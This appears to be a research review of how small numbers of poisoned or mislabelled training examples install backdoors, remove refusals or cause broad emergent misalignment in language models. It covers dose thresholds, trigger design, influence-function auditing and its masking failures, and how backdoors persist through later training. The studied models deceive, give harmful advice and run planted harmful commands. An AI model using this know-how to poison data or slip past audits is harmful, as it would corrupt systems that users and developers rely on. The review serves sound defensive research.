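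Leaving out the inverse Hessian can reverse the sign of a training example's estimated influence. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then estimated how each training image affected its prediction on one test image of a 7. Every 7 in the training set appeared to help when they left out the inverse Hessian, but when they included it, they found that many of the 7s made the model less likely to recognize the test image.

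### Directions that affect few examples

The Hessian of the average loss is an average over examples. Suppose moving the parameters in some direction changes the loss on only $k$ of the $n$ examples, each with curvature $c$ in that direction. The average curvature is then $kc/n$, which is very small when $k$ is small. Its inverse is $n/(kc)$, and the $1/n$ in the influence formula cancels the $n$, leaving $1/(kc)$. An example's influence along that direction therefore depends on how many others share it, not on the size of the dataset. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

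Statisticians know the same effect in ordinary linear regression as leverage. For an example with features $x_i$ in a dataset with feature matrix $X$, the leverage is

$$h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

It measures how far the model's prediction for that example moves when the example's own target moves by one. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters. An example that is alone in having some feature has a leverage of 1, so the model fits it exactly, whatever its target. The effect of removing an example also has an exact formula:

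$$\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}=\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the estimate fitted without example $i$, and $r_i$ is the example's residual, its target minus the model's prediction. The numerator is what an influence function would give. The denominator corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. This correction is negligible for a typical example in a large dataset but very large when the leverage is close to 1.

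Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. When they removed 20 of the other 21 and retrained the model, it misclassified many of the children in the test set. Each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on one of these errors as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients would not have pointed to the children, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

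Some evidence suggests that language models also store rare material in directions with little average curvature. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Each memorized passage has sharp curvature in a different direction, so these directions look flat on average. In one layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. Deleting the flat directions made the model recite much less of its training data, but also made it worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

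Curvature may not separate ordinary examples with wrong labels so cleanly. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to the training data of a small image classifier. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in its first layer, the classifier remained almost as accurate on real photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of image at all. In another experiment, they gave 10% of the real photographs wrong labels, and in the first layer these photographs contributed to highly curved and flat directions in the same proportion as the correctly labelled ones. A mislabelled preference pair about an ordinary request might be similarly hard to pick out by curvature.

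### A worked example

The following illustration uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose $k$ rare examples have a feature that no other example has. Its value is 1 in each of them, they have no other features, and their target is 1. The feature's weight $w$ minimizes

$$\tfrac12k(1-w)^2+\tfrac12\lambda w^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Let $\lambda=5$. The derivative is $-k(1-w)+5w$, and setting it to zero gives

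$$w=\frac{k}{k+5}$$

The weight is 0.17 with one rare example, 0.67 with 10 and 0.98 with 250. The common examples don't appear in the formula because their predictions don't use the feature, so the weight is the same whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Only the penalty holds the weight down, and five rare examples are enough to bring it halfway to its target.

A backdoor resembles this case if its trigger phrase appears in no clean document. That is probably the simplest explanation for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted examples mattered but their share of the data hardly did.

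### When share matters instead

Now suppose that $n$ ordinary examples have the same feature, also with a value of 1, but a target of 0. The weight becomes

$$w=\frac{k}{k+n+5}$$

For $k=250$ rare examples and $n=100{,}000$ others, the rare examples' weight is about 0.0025, almost exactly their share of the data. Raising that weight to one half would take about 100,000 rare examples. A wrong label among thousands of ordinary refusals likewise has a weight close to its share of the data.

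A trigger lets the planted examples avoid this competition. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. In the ridge model, let one feature represent a harmful request and another the trigger. Suppose 250 examples have both features and a target of 1 (comply), while 100,000 have only the first and a target of 0 (refuse). With the same penalty as before, the weight is about 0.00005 for the harmful request and 0.98 for the trigger. The model learns both rules almost perfectly, even though refusals outnumber the planted examples by 400 to one.

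The rare examples' share of the dataset also matters if the penalty grows with the dataset. This happens when a developer averages the loss over all examples and adds a penalty of fixed strength. If the penalty is equivalent to $\lambda=5$ for 1,000 examples, it is equivalent to 500 for 100,000 and 50,000 for 10 million. The weight that 250 rare examples produce then falls from 0.98 to 0.33 to 0.005. Weight decay can have a similar effect, because it shrinks the parameters at every step and a larger dataset usually means more steps without a rare example. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that any such dilution was weak in their models.

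*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses both cases in one model. Each training example provides information about one randomly chosen coordinate out of many, and a small share $\epsilon$ of the examples is poisoned. If each coordinate has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can dominate it, and the total damage is proportional to $\epsilon$. With plenty of clean examples per coordinate, the poison shifts all of them slightly and the damage is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so halving the amount of poison removes three quarters of the damage instead of half. The paper measures a model's overall accuracy on clean data, not the success of a backdoor, but in both settings the effect of the poison depends on the amount of clean data about the same thing, which can be small even in a huge dataset.

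### Masking within a group

In the ridge example, the 250 rare examples almost entirely determine the weight. Yet removing any one of them changes the weight by only about 0.00008, because the other 249 keep it near the same value. The table gives the figures for groups of different sizes, with $\lambda=5$ and no conflicting examples.

| Rare examples | Weight | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
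|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If an auditor ranked these examples by the effect of removing each one alone, the unique example would score about 2,000 times higher than any member of the group of 250. But removing the whole group would have almost six times the effect of removing the unique example. Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes it as one outlier hiding the impact of another and traces it to work from the 1980s.

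*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of removing a set of examples from a regression with one coefficient. The change in the coefficient equals the sum of the removed examples' gradients (up to sign) divided by the remaining curvature. In the ridge example, each of the 250 examples in the group has a gradient of about 0.0196 in size, and these sum to 4.9. Removing the group reduces the curvature from 255 to 5, so the true effect is 4.9 divided by 5, or 0.98. Adding up the individual influence scores amounts to dividing by 255 instead, which gives 0.02.

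The true effect is therefore 51 times the sum of the scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive this factor for copies of a single example. It is largest when few other examples lie in the same direction as the removed ones. The factor differs between groups, so the scores can misrank groups as well as underestimate their effects, although the ranking held up well on the real datasets that Koh and colleagues tested.

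An influence function can also miss a single example that the model has memorized. Suppose there is one rare example and the penalty is only 0.01. The weight is 0.99, and removing the example would reduce it to zero. But the model already fits the example so well that its gradient is only 0.01, so the influence function estimates the effect as about 0.01. The example's leverage is 0.99, so the correction from ordinary regression would multiply that estimate by about 100, which brings it close to the true effect.

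An auditor cannot reliably avoid masking by deleting the most influential example, recalculating and repeating. Konrad and Kuschnig show how this greedy search can fail with only five data points. In their example, the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, but the search picks it first and can never drop it. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines similar failures of greedy methods in linear regression. In the ridge example, the search would also be unlikely to start on the group of 250, because the effect of a deletion reaches 0.02 only when about ten are left.

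Trying every possible set of examples is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking all sets of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Their algorithm finds the most influential set exactly and quickly by scoring examples on both their gradient and the curvature lost by removing them. It works for a single regression coefficient, which is much simpler than the behaviour of a language model with billions of parameters.

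### When a single example is enough

A single example can have as much effect as many others if its feature value is large. If the rare feature in the ridge example has a value of 16 instead of 1, it adds $16^2=256$ to the curvature. The model's prediction for that example is $256/261$, or 0.98, about as close to the target as it would be with 250 examples of value 1.

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use this idea to prove that one poisoned example can be enough to install a backdoor. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker either knew the clean data exactly or could add a constant but possibly large number of poisoned examples. Here the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, a limit on their size and the training settings. The proof covers regularized linear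 models and, under further assumptions, neural networks with several layers.

The attack works because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given set of examples, so the clean data hardly constrains the model along that direction. For linear classifiers, the required size of the poisoned example grows with the number of clean examples multiplied by their overlap with the chosen direction. If there is no overlap, the required size doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, as in the ridge example. In that case, the poisoned linear model also behaves exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs.

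The theorem shows that a dataset's size alone is no protection, but it doesn't show that one bad conversation could corrupt a language model. An attacker can't make a sentence sixteen times larger the way they could scale a vector, so they would usually have to repeat it. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would notice such an extreme example.

Koh and Liang found that changing one training example, even imperceptibly, can reverse a model's answer. They trained the last layer of an image classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then tried to reverse its answer on each of the 591 test photographs it had classified correctly, choosing a new alteration each time. Altering one training photograph reversed 57% of the answers, and altering ten reversed all but one. The alterations moved the training photographs in directions in which the training data varied little.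 There were many such directions because the last layer had 2,048 input features and only 1,800 examples to constrain them.

### What deep networks add

A neural network learns most from the examples it predicts badly. When a model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its score for that token has size $1-p$. A token with a probability of 1% produces a gradient of 0.99, as much as 99 tokens predicted with 99% confidence combined. An answer that the pretrained model would almost never give can therefore affect each training step much more than a typical answer, at least until the model has learned it.

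Rare examples can also disturb the training process. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, tracked the loss on every training image of a classifier and picked out the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. They found pairs of small groups that shared a prominent feature but needed opposite responses to it. For instance, blue sky usually means the image shows a plane, but some images with sky show something else. A step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on one group and raises it on the other, and the next step does the reverse. These swings can grow until the loss on the whole dataset jumps. In text, the colon is a similar feature, since either "the" or a line break may follow it.

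These outliers have much larger gradients than random examples and much more curvature, even along the sharpest direction of the overall loss. Curvature depends on the size of a feature as well as its frequency, so this is consistent with the finding that rare examples lie in flat directions. In the ridge model, 20 examples with a feature value of 10 contribute as much curvature as 2,000 with a value of 1. The two kinds of outlier also differ in what they affect. Opposing groups make training unstable, but they partly cancel each other, and the network gradually learns to rely less on the feature they share. A large gradient during training therefore does not prove a large influence on the finished model.

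Ridge regression has a single best solution, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but neural networks train step by step and forget between exposures to an example. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) finds that models lose newly acquired facts at a rate that follows a power law in the number of training steps. If a fact recurs at intervals longer than a certain threshold, the model never learns it. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) finds that models learn frequent tokens faster and are less likely to forget them.

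Forgetting should make the poisoned share of the data matter more, because the same 250 documents are further apart in a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues saw no sign of this, even though their largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as their smallest. This may be partly because larger models forget less, as *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports. How the poisoned examples are grouped does seem to matter, because the model needed more of them in total when Souly and colleagues put more into each batch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

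### Where the linear picture stops being a guide

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network, and the Hessian may even have negative curvature in some directions. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This constant matters most in the flat directions where rare examples have their influence. With a damping of 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls by about 1%, while the inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping makes the calculation stable, but it can hide the rare examples an auditor wants to find.

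The formula also treats the loss as a quadratic function near the trained parameters. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) tested this on language models with 150 million parameters by continuing their training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The results matched real training late in the run but not early on. However, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that the approximation typically breaks down quickly while the real network stays stable. The approximation should work better for fine-tuning, which usually moves the parameters less than pretraining does, but it is least reliable for the examples that change a model most.

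Pretraining runs by Halder and colleagues also suggest a problem with influence functions. Starting from the influence function, they prove that if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, the damage from a small share of poisoned data should generally grow with the square of that share. In the language models they trained, the damage instead grew with a power of the share that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that the cause is many very flat directions in the loss, which a model has too little time to learn fully.

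The main difference from ridge regression is that a network learns its own features and uses them for many purposes. A ridge weight affects only inputs that have its feature. In the photographs of dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped the network recognize a particular fish were of dogs. The models that Paulo and colleagues trained on bad career advice also gave misaligned answers to other questions. The ridge example explains how a few examples can determine the weight of a feature that only they have, but it doesn't show how much other behaviour will change when a network uses the same feature elsewhere.

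## How few examples can install a behaviour, and how long it lasts

As few as ten training examples have changed a language model's behaviour, while other changes have taken thousands. The number depends mostly on how simple the behaviour is and on what the model learns about the same inputs from the rest of the data. These two factors also explain much about which behaviours survive further training.

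### Behaviour that needs a trigger

The most extensive evidence on small numbers of examples comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained separate models on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

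Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor by having each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results (a measure of how unpredictable a text is). An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training. They tested nothing in between, so the threshold could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

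Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. If that percentage had mattered much, the largest model should have been far harder to affect.

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so the team also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new data, and the success rate again depended on how many of them the model had seen. It made little difference whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

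Fine-tuning required even fewer examples. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples gave the German backdoor a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The planted share was 5 to 9% in the smallest set and below 0.1% in the largest. Souly and colleagues fitted curves in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more than dataset size. When they raised it sixteenfold, the number needed in a set of 1,000 fell from 90 to 20.

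They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. But the training set contained exactly one ordinary refusal of a harmful request for every planted example. The part that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which teach the model little about how to answer harmful ones. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but not that a few hundred planted examples would still work among 100,000 refusals. The ridge example suggests they could, because the trigger distinguishes them from the refusals.

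### Weakened refusals

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals without any trigger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on ten openly harmful examples was enough to make it comply with nearly any harmful request. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals, though much less.

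Luxi He and colleagues followed this up in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) by investigating which harmless examples make a model less safe when it is fine-tuned on them. They selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations most resembled those of known harmful ones, then fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on them. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems, which a reader would be unlikely to flag.

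Ten harmful examples were enough when they made up the entire fine-tuning set, with no other data to counteract them. In a developer's real data, harmful examples sit among many others, as in the 378,000 preference pairs that Goodfire searched for the source of OLMo 2's weakened refusals, so the figure of ten may not apply there.

Refusals also seem to depend on a rather small change to the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that a single direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) controls whether it refuses, and that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. If these findings are right, a handful of harmful examples only has to change how the answer begins, because the model can produce the rest from what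 it learned in pretraining.

Harmless data has also caused trouble in later models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers. After five to ten training steps, the model started to become mildly incoherent and gave some misaligned responses. They don't suggest that any particular examples were the cause, and the effect may come from the abrupt change of style as much as from the content.

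### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect.

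Wang and colleagues wrote sets of 6,000 questions on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code had. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes did slightly more harm than obvious ones, and a reviewer who skims is more likely to miss them.

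Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they responded to a standard set of harmful requests largely as they had before.

Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of wrong answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice, or about 1,500 bad examples, but only at 75% for code, or about 4,500. Paulo and colleagues needed far fewer when they trained on bad career advice alone. Training on 1% of their 5,900 examples had little effect, but training on 5%, or about 295, misaligned the model as much as training on the full set.

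Roughly 300 bad examples were enough to cause misalignment on their own, while a similar number mixed with 5,700 correct answers produced no visible misalignment in Wang and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because the models and topics differ, but it fits the ridge model well. Correct health advice directly opposes incorrect health advice, and no trigger marks which questions should get which kind of answer, so the proportion of bad examples matters.

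Mixing bad examples with unrelated data gives less clear results. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added incorrect medical answers to a general instruction set and measured honesty as whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. With 1% bad data, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test of deception, Qwen needed about 2% bad data to show an effect, and Llama about 30%.

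Those thresholds look more precise than they are. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%, which is too erratic to support an exact threshold. Still, the difference between the two models on the honesty test suggests that no single safe percentage applies to every model.

The share of bad data may partly be a proxy for how well the model has learned the bad examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that, during training, misalignment usually rises with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. Correct answers of the same kind slow the learning of bad examples, but unrelated data does not necessarily slow it.

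### Misalignment that good data hides

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can make misalignment depend on context. They trained models on the insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the models almost always gave acceptable answers to the usual harmless questions. But many answers to the same questions were misaligned when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the models to format their answers as Python strings.

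*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related experiment in which the examples of bad medical advice carried a trigger. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in both experiments.

| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | With a trigger or code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
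| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice only | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with the most benign data tested | 0.5% | 18.5% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% hardly changed either column. The conversations provide plenty of evidence about how to answer ordinary questions but almost none about questions that look like code, so the model can fit both parts of the data at once. The format of the bad examples served as a trigger, although nobody had planted one.

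Content can play the same role. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, all of them for fish dishes. The model answered general questions normally. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

The smallest example in their paper comes from an earlier dataset by Betley and colleagues. It contains 90 personal questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions also share an unusual formatting instruction. When that instruction appeared in a prompt, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general test questions. Without it, the model behaved normally. The 90 examples make up less than 3% of the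 set, and their effect comes from the combination of answers, so an auditor would not delete an individual one such as the answer about Wagner.

The dose-response curve an auditor measures therefore depends on the test questions. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 25% or 75% bad data is where misalignment shows on ordinary questions, but a smaller share may already have changed the model.

### The persona account

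Feldman's long-tail theory could explain why a model trained on wrong advice about brakes gives more wrong advice about brakes, but not why it also suggests robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to what a model learns in pretraining. To predict text by all sorts of writers and characters, it has to represent many personas, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on 6,000 wrong answers tends to strengthen an existing persona that gives bad advice, rather than teach the model each mistake separately, because strengthening the persona makes all 6,000 answers more probable at once. The persona's other habits become more probable too.

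Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a general version in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, a fine-tuning example is also evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. That would explain why, in a control from the original experiment, fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced no broad misalignment on ordinary questions when users had asked for the code to use in teaching. A well-meaning assistant would presumably have written it too.

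Wang and colleagues tested the explanation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few inputs. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then added each feature to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, to see whether it caused misalignment.

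The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the next strongest features were related to sarcasm. A more direct clue came from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. After training that rewarded bad answers, some wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

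Other researchers have since found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering a single feature. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the likely source of these features. Stories about villains and domination recurred in the documents they retrieved.

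Such features might only describe a model that has already gone wrong, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares them with random directions as a control. This makes it more likely that the persona was there first and that fine-tuning made use of it.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence from whole datasets. A language model read fine-tuning sets and rated how strongly each would push a model towards each of 16 faults, such as deception or flattery. A set's highest rating for any single fault correlated at 0.79 with the number of faults that appeared after training, so data that strongly teaches one fault tends to teach others too.

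The account is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets produce different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none of those mixtures matches what any single feature produces. Rao and colleagues found that another reported signature of emergent misalignment, a sudden turn in the direction of an adapter's parameters, didn't consistently coincide with misbehaviour. Conditional misalignment further complicates the account, because the same model can behave like a different character depending on the format of the question. Even the control trained on insecure code for teaching can give misaligned answers. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%.

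If the persona account is broadly right, it complicates data attribution in two ways. Any piece of bad advice can strengthen the persona, so thousands of examples can mask one another's influence. The persona also starts to strengthen before misaligned answers appear. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the main persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when none of the test answers were misaligned.

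### What later training removes

Developers usually train models in more than one stage, so a behaviour that a few examples install may not reach users. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first weakened at different speeds, for reasons the team couldn't identify. Clean data removed backdoors more effectively in fine-tuning, where 100,000 harmless examples brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero.

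Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour was far more efficient. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by giving the models questions in German with answers in English. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and at least 100 brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. But a developer with a hidden backdoor wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, as the researchers did.

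Ordinary safety training can have the same effect if it happens to cover the subject of the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests after a trigger. After the researchers ran DPO on clean preference pairs about harmlessness, the models behaved much the same with and without the trigger.

Backdoors have proved more durable in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) began with backdoors that worked every time, installed with 2,500 planted and 2,500 clean examples. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean programming examples reduced the backdoors' success rate to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which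 a model learns from how well its own attempts succeed, the rates were 44% and 55%. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so the small rises are probably noise, but reinforcement learning clearly didn't eliminate the backdoors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, planting documents only in the pretraining data, and then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent run a harmful command. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

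With planted text at 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model failed this test on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A different trigger was much less effective, with failure rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages, but its effect persisted through the clean stages about as well. Smaller models were less vulnerable. For the more effective trigger, the final failure rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

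The backdoor was barely detectable after pretraining, and clean fine-tuning made it easier to detect by teaching the model the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. An auditor who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of it, and the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks.

The results are less alarming at small doses. With the less effective trigger and 2,500 planted documents, the final model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 20.0% with 500,000. Each figure comes from a single run, and the first two are too noisy to rank. The 2,500 documents had very little effect compared with the 250 that made models produce gibberish. An exact command may be harder to learn, or the later training may have removed most of the behaviour, and the experiment can't distinguish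 between these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the corpus, because the corpus stayed the same size.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* both ran DPO on preference pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF collection. DPO disabled the backdoor for harmful requests in the first paper but left the backdoor for agent commands almost unchanged in the second. The experiments differ in several other ways, but the most likely reason for the different results is that the pairs concern harmful requests and contain nothing about running commands.

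Emergent misalignment at first seemed very easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. Training on good advice in one subject apparently improves a model's answers in others, just as training on bad advice worsens them.

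Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In their first experiment, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Part of the apparent recovery may have been a change of style. This doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier result, because the model and data were different, but it is a reason not to rely on a figure like 120 examples without checking whether the good and bad answers differ in length or style.

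Dubiński and colleagues also tested a longer correction. They took GPT-4o models that had been misaligned by insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. Misalignment on ordinary questions fell almost to zero. With the Python formatting instruction it was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and concentrated in two of the eight questions. That is far below the 20 to 40% they saw with mixed datasets, and training on good data afterwards clearly helps, but a model with this much remaining misalignment would still pass the usual tests.

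### Why rare facts are different

Models don't learn every fact that appears in a few hundred documents, even if 250 documents can install a backdoor in a model of any size. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 25% for questions with 10 such documents to more than 55% for those with 10,000.

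The results for facts and backdoors don't conflict at low document counts, since ten documents are far fewer than the 100 with which Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed. It is unclear why models keep improving on facts up to thousands of documents, well past the number at which the backdoor was fully reliable.

The distinction between the number of examples and their share of the training data doesn't resolve this by itself. Kandpal and colleagues compared facts within the same training set, where a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share. Gu and colleagues separated the two, and in their experiment, repeating each invented biography thousands of times did not help while the biographies' share of the data stayed low.

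The cases differ in how much the model has to learn and how much the documents help. All 250 planted documents teach the same response to the same trigger, which appears nowhere else, and the test repeats that trigger exactly. For a trivia question, documents that mention a person and a town may not say that the person was born there, other documents link the name to other things, and the question is worded differently from the documents. The model also has to store each fact separately, in competition with millions of others. The agent backdoor lies in between. It involves a single association, but the model has to reproduce an exact command in unfamiliar situations, and 2,500 documents were barely enough.

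The share of planted examples matters in other cases where they compete with the rest of the data. According to *Phantom Transfer* (2026), one kind of poisoning worked as well with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. The share also determined the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured, where no trigger limited the damage to particular inputs.

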